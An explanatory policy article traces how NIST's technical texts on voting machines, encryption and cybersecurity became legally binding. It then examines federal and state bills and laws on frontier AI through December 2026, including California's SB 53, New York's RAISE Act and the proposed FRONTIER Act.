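Federal law does not require anyone to use a certified voting machine, but states can. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Election Assistance Commission Updates Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* lists 11 states and Washington, D.C., that require full federal certification, and 38 states and D.C. that use some part of the federal programme. Shanton points out that state adoption gives the guidelines considerable influence over the machines that manufacturers develop and sell.

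The 2002 Act also made one part of the older Federal Election Commission guidelines compulsory nationwide. Voting systems in federal elections must meet the error rate in the version that was in force when the Act became law. This is a close precedent for a statute that would take a numerical limit from a technical document on AI. The drawback is that the number stays fixed even if the commission later adopts a better one.

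### Twenty years with the same guidelines

The drafting committee started work in July 2004, and the commission adopted the first version of its guidelines in December 2005. The full certification programme began in January 2007, and the earliest certificate on the commission's list dates from February 2009.

Updates took much longer. From 2010 to 2014 the commission had too few members to vote, so it could not revise the guidelines or accredit a laboratory that was waiting. It adopted a modest update, version 1.1, in March 2015. Manufacturers could still submit modified versions of existing machines under version 1.0. They generally did, and none ever had a machine certified to version 1.1.

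In 2017 the Election Assistance Commission expected to adopt version 2.0 of its voting system guidelines in the first half of 2018, according to an archived copy of its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, but it did not adopt them until February 2021. The commissioners accredited the first laboratory for version 2.0 in November 2022, and Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 became the first certified machine in July 2025, according to the commission's *The EAC Announces First Certified Voting System to Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2025). Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard* reports that several Virginia localities will first use the machine in the November 2026 election, almost six years after the commission adopted version 2.0.

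Most certified machines meet much older requirements. Of the 88 systems in the Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026), 81 are certified to the 2005 guidelines, five to guidelines from 2002 and two to version 2.0. The old certificates remain valid, and replacing every machine after each revision would be expensive. But some election officials and manufacturers complained that the delay in updating the guidelines made it harder to deal with new security threats.

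The drafting committee had tried to speed up revision by having commissioners vote only on broad principles while the commission's staff maintained the detailed technical requirements. The commission dropped this plan after an internal legal opinion questioned whether the 2002 Act allowed it. A law on frontier AI could avoid the problem by stating who may update a test and how.

Formal procedures can also protect a standard from political pressure, and CAISI's tests have no comparable protection. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to amend version 2.0, including its rules on paper records and barcodes, and to rescind certificates based on earlier standards. The commission drafted a revision, but in July NIST's committee postponed its vote on the draft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14248* (2025). The revision still lacked approval in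 October 2026, according to the manufacturer ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is the closest model for the AI RMF, but it has become much less binding than the three texts above. NIST published it in 2014, mainly for companies that run critical infrastructure. The 2018 version had five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST divided these into categories and subcategories of desirable outcomes, and organisations could write profiles that emphasised the outcomes most important to them. The AI RMF has the same structure.

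The Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary for companies, but federal agencies have had to use it since May 2017, when President Trump ordered their heads to manage cybersecurity risk with it and to report on how they would do so. An auditor can criticise an agency for never using the framework but can't easily fail one for using it badly, because the framework does not specify how well an agency must achieve each outcome. Lieu's proposal to make agencies use the AI RMF would have the same weakness.

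NIST paired the subcategories in the Cybersecurity Framework with references to more detailed standards and guidelines. A regulator that wants requirements it can inspect against can require compliance with one of those documents. In 2024 NIST had far fewer detailed documents that a regulator of frontier AI could use in this way.

### Which conditions did frontier AI meet in 2024?

NIST's texts on encryption, defence contracting and voting became enforceable because five conditions held, at least roughly. The texts were testable, and competent people were available to do the testing. An organisation was willing to enforce the results and had a legal basis for doing so. The thing being tested also stayed the same long enough for the results to remain meaningful.

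In each of these other fields, the binding guidance has a list of specific requirements and a separate set of instructions for testing them. NIST had written neither for dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models. NIST AI 800-1 was still a draft, and it left developers to choose the tests and set the risk tolerances.

There were some competent assessors, such as those at the American and British AI safety institutes, but not nearly enough for a compulsory system. NIST knew how to accredit laboratories from its work on encryption and voting systems. But an accreditor has to check that a laboratory can carry out a particular test correctly, so NIST could not do much until there was a test.

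BIS could only demand information under the Defense Production Act, and no agency was generally responsible for keeping dangerous models off the market. Government buyers could have enforced a standard in a more limited way by refusing to buy models without a certificate, as they do with encryption products.

The law that makes FIPS 140 binding might have supported a standard for protecting agencies' AI systems from theft or tampering. But because that law concerns the security of federal systems, it probably could not have covered a member of the public asking a commercial chatbot for help with a pathogen. A contract clause could have gone further by requiring any developer that wanted government business to report results on a common test, or even to meet a limit. However, a developer could have avoided the clause by giving up government work, and the clause would have needed a test to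 refer to.

Stability may be the hardest condition for AI to meet. A voting machine can stay in use for years, but NIST has had serious trouble with encryption software, which changes much more often. A frontier developer can change a model's training, its safeguards or the tools it can use, and each change may affect how dangerous the model is. If testing took 348 days, as recent encryption validations did, the developer might have replaced the model before it was certified. The test would also need replacing as models improved, and NIST took 18 years to replace FIPS 140-2.

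SP 800-171 suggests a way around part of this problem, because its requirements apply to an organisation's practices rather than to a particular product. A company's access controls and incident procedures change less often than its models. A similar standard for frontier developers could require them to limit who can copy a model's weights, keep records of every safety test and report serious incidents. An assessor could check these practices even if nobody had agreed on how to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons.

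Protection against theft would have been the easiest subject for a first binding standard on frontier AI in 2024. NIST already had detailed security requirements in SP 800-171, some auditors knew how to check them, and the Department of Defense had shown how to score compliance with them. NIST would still have had to add protections for model weights, because it wrote SP 800-171 for unclassified government information, and a foreign intelligence service might try much harder to steal a frontier model. Such a standard could have kept a dangerous model away from thieves, but assessors could not have used it to judge whether the developer should release that model to the public.

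## Which AI bills and laws have attached legal duties to NIST's work?

By early December 2026, no federal law required a frontier developer to follow anything NIST had written, but some states had gone further. California requires the largest developers to explain how they use national standards, and Texas gives companies a narrow defence if they follow NIST's generative AI profile. Colorado passed a law that relied much more heavily on the AI RMF, but replaced that law before it took effect. Most of the serious proposals in Congress would have NIST measure and advise, and would give any power to license, inspect or punish to another body.

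### The designs of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed a process for writing safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and some means of making them comply. Many later proposals resemble this design. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would develop the standards with government support. Companies could start voluntarily, but the paper argued that governments would eventually have to step in, perhaps by letting a regulator fine developers or license frontier models.

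Under this design, the body that writes the standards need not be the one that enforces them. Members of Congress divided the jobs in several ways:

| Design | Who writes | Who checks | Who punishes | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Mostly left open | A new oversight body, by audit | The same body, and courts | Never a bill in that form |
| Federal AI Risk Management Act, November 2023 | NIST and OMB | Federal agencies | No penalty for developers | Lapsed in January 2025 |
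| Thune–Klobuchar bill, November 2023 | NIST and the Commerce Department | Companies, which certify themselves | Commerce | Passed committee in July 2024, then lapsed |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | An oversight body, possibly in Commerce | The same body | The same body, by refusing a licence | Became a bill in December 2024, then lapsed |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, April 2024 | The AI Safety Institute, inside NIST | The institute, with companies' consent | Nobody | Passed committee in July 2024, then lapsed |

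Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed the sharpest break with voluntary guidance. Their outline would have required a licence for sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To get one, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing before release and reporting incidents. In the outline, the senators said little about who would write the tests. In their 2025 bill, they chose the Department of Energy over NIST. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have had 90 days to start standardised evaluations, some classified, of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

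The bill from John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would have given NIST the most work that could lead to a penalty. NIST would have researched standards and recommended safeguards for agencies' use of AI. The Commerce Department would have issued testing standards for "critical-impact" systems, and companies would have certified that they met them. As introduced, the bill let Commerce fine a company that broke the rules and, if the violation was intentional, stop it from deploying a system. But "critical-impact" meant uses such as running critical infrastructure, identifying people by their faces, and criminal justice, so it probably would not have covered a general chatbot that could help with a pathogen. The bill would also have had NIST research standards for tracing the origin of online content.

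Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed a framework for frontier models that covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks and would have required companies to get a licence before deploying a model. Their options for an overseer included a new agency, the Department of Energy, and Commerce, where NIST and BIS could have shared the work. They chose Commerce in their December 2024 bill, which would have created a new office to review models. The bill had no realistic chance of passing because that Congress ended two weeks later and Romney was retiring.

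The other two bills would not have bound developers. The Federal AI Risk Management Act would have required agencies to use the AI RMF, and could have affected AI companies only through the terms of government contracts. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute but left its standards voluntary. The same idea appears in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February of that year.

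### The dispute over who should write the standards

Supporters of NIST can point to its experience and to companies' willingness to talk to it. There is also a good argument for having different agencies write and enforce a test, because an agency that has to defend its fines in court may prefer a test that is easy to defend over one that measures the danger well.

That January, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman and a central figure in the 2026 bills, said that the unit's evaluations help to create "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", MeriTalk reported. On this view, NIST would work out once how to test a model, and the regulators of medicine, banking or aviation would each decide what result to require. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should write the unit into law, but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he called "what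 NIST is really good at".

NIST's tools work well for a model that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator is already in place to use them, but much less well for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a weapon, because no federal regulator had the general job of preventing that.

That gap is the main argument for a new agency. A single body could demand information, set the limit and punish developers, and the public would know whom to blame. But it would take years to build and would compete with AI companies for the few experts NIST has struggled to hire. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that companies might capture a licensing body, and that licences could protect established developers from new competitors.

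Private verifiers are the third option. They can pay more than the government, and several of them could try different methods, but a developer may shop for a lenient one. Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, argues that if only a handful of firms can do the work, the wait for an assessment could keep products off the market much as a ban would. That worry is reasonable, given the long queues for encryption certificates. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, doubts that outside testers can replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

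Different bodies can design a test, run it and set the pass mark. For example, NIST could design Misuse Test A and private laboratories could run it, but another body would have to decide what score passes. The 2026 bills differ mainly in which body would make that decision.

### The budget office's rules for agencies

The federal government did impose duties on its own agencies through OMB memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024 as Executive Order 14110 had instructed. Agencies had until 1 December to apply minimum practices to any AI that affected people's safety or rights, including assessing its likely impact, testing it in realistic conditions and monitoring it in use. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver.

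The executive order had told OMB to draw on the AI RMF and other sources where appropriate. But the memorandum required agencies to follow OMB's own list of requirements and offered the framework as a source of further good practice. So NIST's ideas became compulsory where OMB restated them as requirements, and the rest of the framework stayed optional.

Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which encourages faster adoption of AI. It gave agencies a year to apply a shorter list of practices, including testing before deployment, to a single category of "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. A companion memorandum covers purchasing, so agencies can pass some requirements on to sellers.

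Neither version governs a developer's decision to release a model to the public. A company that sells a chatbot to a benefits office may have to provide evidence of how the chatbot performs there, but neither version covers the company's dealings with anyone else.

### Colorado and Texas

State legislatures were more willing to name NIST. The table shows how four bills and laws refer to its work and what legal effect each reference has.

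| Bill or law | Reference to NIST or national standards | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | A user's risk programme must be reasonable in light of the AI RMF or an equivalent, and complying with the framework helps in court | A duty and a defence | Replaced before it took effect |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | A company that finds its own violation by internal review is protected if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile or an equivalent | A narrow defence | In force since January 2026 |
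| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers must consider guidance from NIST and its AI Safety Institute | A duty to consider | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers must publish how they approach incorporating national standards | A duty to explain | In force since January 2026 |

Colorado's law of May 2024 dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. An employer that used a high-risk system needed a risk management programme, and whether the programme was reasonable depended partly on how it compared with the AI RMF. A company also had a defence against liability if it discovered a violation, for example through red-teaming, fixed it, and otherwise complied with both the AI RMF and an international management standard, or with an equivalent framework.

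NIST says the AI RMF is not a checklist, so it is unclear what complying with it means. If an employer had adopted 50 of the 72 subcategories and could explain why it left out the rest, NIST would have no objection, but a Colorado court would have had to decide whether the employer had complied, with little guidance in NIST's text.

The Colorado law also referred to the "latest version" of the framework, so a revision by NIST could have changed what the state expected of employers. If NIST had followed the White House's instruction to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion while the original law was in force, a state law against discrimination would have referred to a framework with less material on discrimination.

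Colorado's law was the strongest link a state had made between NIST's framework and a legal duty, but the state replaced it after two years, before it took effect. Colorado postponed the law from February to June 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The state acted before any court had ruled on challenges from the AI developer xAI and the US Justice Department, which has a task force for contesting state AI laws.

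Texas's more cautious law forbids developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. The state attorney general enforces it. A company is protected if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including user feedback and adversarial testing. NIST's generative AI profile appears only in the provision for internal reviews, which protects a company that finds the violation this way and "substantially complies" with the profile or another recognised framework.

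A company whose red team finds the violation therefore doesn't need NIST's profile. The Texas law would also rarely apply to the main frontier risks, because a developer whose model helps a terrorist almost never intended it to. Following NIST's 31 CBRN actions would give such a developer a defence, but Texas is unlikely to charge it anyway.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 was the first state bill aimed specifically at frontier models. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to pay for annual outside audits. Developers would also have had to consider applicable guidance from NIST, the AI Safety Institute and other reputable bodies. A developer that read NIST AI 800-1, rejected it and recorded its reasons would arguably have met this requirement, but a court might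 still have used the rejected advice as evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

A year later he signed SB 53, which relies more on publicity than on a general duty of care. It applies most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

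The law does not name NIST in that clause or define "national standard." NIST's guidance would fit OMB's very broad definition of a standard, but a company could argue that voluntary advice from one agency does not qualify as a national standard. Either way, the company only has to describe its approach, and a statement such as "We review NIST's publications and adopt those parts that suit our models" might well be enough.

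However, a developer's duty to comply with its published framework can turn a NIST recommendation into an obligation. Suppose a developer's framework says it will follow the July 2024 draft of NIST AI 800-1 and have independent outside experts red-team every frontier model. If it then releases a model that only its own employees have tested, it has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty. A second developer that never promised outside experts would not break its framework by doing the same. As with risk tolerance in the AI RMF, the companies that commit to the most face the strictest obligations.

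SB 53 also allows for federal guidance in its rules on incident reporting, though this provision has attracted less attention. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards that developers may follow instead. A developer that says it will do so and then fails violates California law. A NIST document on incident reporting could therefore become enforceable if it were strict enough and the office designated it, although NIST would not enforce it. The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a 2026 bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI, with common definitions and a national database. It is doubtful that a voluntary programme could qualify,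 but a state might find its definitions useful.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports, so NIST's place in it is much the same as in California's law. Illinois's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related".

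These state laws can make a developer publish its limit on dangerous answers and keep to it, which NIST could not do. None of them sets the limit itself or specifies a test.

### A statute for the centre inside NIST

At the start of 2026, no law established CAISI. On 18 June, Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, which would establish the unit in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it in NIST. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously a week later. Members put off deciding how much money the centre needed and how many specially paid experts it could hire.

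The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that members considered, would give the centre useful duties. The centre would evaluate American and foreign models, work on protection against theft and jailbreaks, and define which AI systems matter for national or economic security. It would also help NIST's laboratories develop standards, and find out whether companies were adopting them and what was stopping those that weren't. Nobody now has good evidence on either question. A report that four out of five frontier developers ignored a guideline, for example, would give Congress a much better reason to make it compulsory.

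But the bill would give the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The centre would still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. It could publish its evaluations but would not have to, so the White House could stop publication as easily as it did in June 2026. The section would expire after five years.

The bill would also make it harder for regulators to use NIST's work. If a developer told the centre that its model had given 40 usable answers on Misuse Test A, no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the related activity, and the centre could not publish it without the developer's consent. The rule resembles the one that already covers cybersecurity information, and it would encourage companies to be frank. But officials who knew about a dangerous result might have to obtain it again by another route before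 acting on it.

The committee's other AI bills follow the same pattern. On the day it approved H.R. 9363, it also approved bills calling for NIST to provide voluntary guidelines on preparing federal data for AI, voluntary resources for documenting models, and the voluntary programme for reporting flaws.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would add voluntary standards for protecting models against distillation attacks, in which outsiders copy a model's abilities by studying its answers. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but that the bill sets no deadline for developing them. The lack of a deadline seems a missed opportunity, because protection against theft is the frontier subject on which NIST was closest to an enforceable text.

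### The FRONTIER Act and its new under secretary

A tougher federal bill takes the legally binding work away from NIST. In early June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft that would have had CAISI certify "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, to audit frontier developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The role would have resembled NIST's work with encryption and voting laboratories, and would have given CAISI power over who could evaluate a model.

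The two members then divided the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July, which gives the power to license verifiers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Congressional procedure may explain part of this change, since the new bill went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The change also keeps NIST from becoming a regulator. However, it requires a new office, and Obernolte had complained in January about successive administrations creating new agencies.

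Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the work would go as follows:

1. Within 180 days, the under secretary issues regulations with minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and reviews them every year.
2. Large developers publish a framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they have done so.
3. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed IVO. It judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company follows them.
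4. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
5. The Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. Breaking the order can cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can mean up to ten years in prison.

The bill's provisions on minimum requirements and frameworks do not name NIST. They cover how a developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". That wording is looser than California's, but the AI RMF fits it better than it fits California's because the RMF is a framework and arguably not a standard. The under secretary could make a NIST text binding on developers by copying it into the regulations, but those provisions would not require this.

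Each applicant for a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. Two verifiers might use quite different tests, so a developer could pass with one and fail with the other. To discourage leniency, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A common test from NIST would make the under secretary's job much easier, because she could compare every verifier's results on the same scale.

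The bill defines how much risk is acceptable, which no earlier text in this history had done for frontier models. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The result depends heavily on numbers nobody can measure well. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will contribute to an attack costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, and almost any popular product brings larger benefits. If the attack is a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model may fail the test. GovAI had warned in 2024 that estimates of this kind were too unreliable for release decisions.

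NIST's best chance of legal influence is in the section on emergency orders. Before finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary must apply any relevant methods "the Secretary has published" and attach the resulting assessment. NIST is part of the Secretary's department, so a testing method it publishes might count. If it did, a developer could challenge a final order in court by arguing that the Secretary had ignored or misapplied the method. The method would bind the government more than the company. The Secretary could still issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, without any technical assessment.

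The under secretary would have little protection from political pressure. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint her without Senate confirmation, and she would write rules for companies that lobby both her department and the White House. She would at least have to follow the same public rulemaking procedure as other regulators. That procedure lets companies and critics comment on the rules and then sue, a safeguard that NIST's guidance has never had.

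### Voluntary arrangements and a role for the NSA

While Congress debated these bills, the White House preferred agreements that companies could leave, such as the early access to models in Trump's order of 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409. The order also moves the measurement of cyber abilities away from NIST. The letter from the Office of Senator Budd says that the order has the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmarking process and decide which models it covers. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. (CIO Dive's account of the order also counts NIST among the bodies involved in choosing the models.)

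A classified benchmark can help officials judge a model before its release, and keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training for them. But such a benchmark is poorly suited to a general legal duty, partly because a court could review a failure only in closed proceedings.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no one can enforce it in court. The auditor could check that a company had the controls it claimed, but would need a standard to judge whether they were sufficient, and NIST had not finished one.

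Gottheimer wants to make the early reviews compulsory. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would have Commerce write regulations with the NSA and the Defense Department. Developers would give the NSA access to covered models before release, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. A company could generally deploy the model only if it followed the NSA's recommendations or the government missed the deadline. If the reviewers had too few staff to finish in time, models could therefore be released without a complete review.

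The NSA has the clearances and technical skill that NIST lacks. But its recommendations could differ from one model to the next without any published text explaining why, and outsiders have reason to want one after the weakened random-number generator.

Other members of Congress still want NIST to have a central role. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, which would set up a NIST-led process to test and verify models. Gottheimer's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to maintain standards for organisations that use AI agents.

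### Federal law against state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. These are the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the bill passed in that form, its clause on national standards would override California's, and the under secretary's minimum requirements would matter far more than any state provision on NIST.

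Trahan changed course after the elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal rules would set a minimum and states could keep stricter ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build better AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

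Industry groups dislike a federal floor because companies would still face different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a consistent national approach at a panel on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to an earlier plan to block state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". A floor would also create a technical problem, because someone would have to decide whether a state's law was stricter than the federal one. That is hard when the two laws rely on different tests and nobody has compared the tests.

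In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined bill ready for a vote in December. None of the bills the science committee approved had reached the House floor by then, and at the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as the bills of 2023 and 2024 did, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but to enact a law they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
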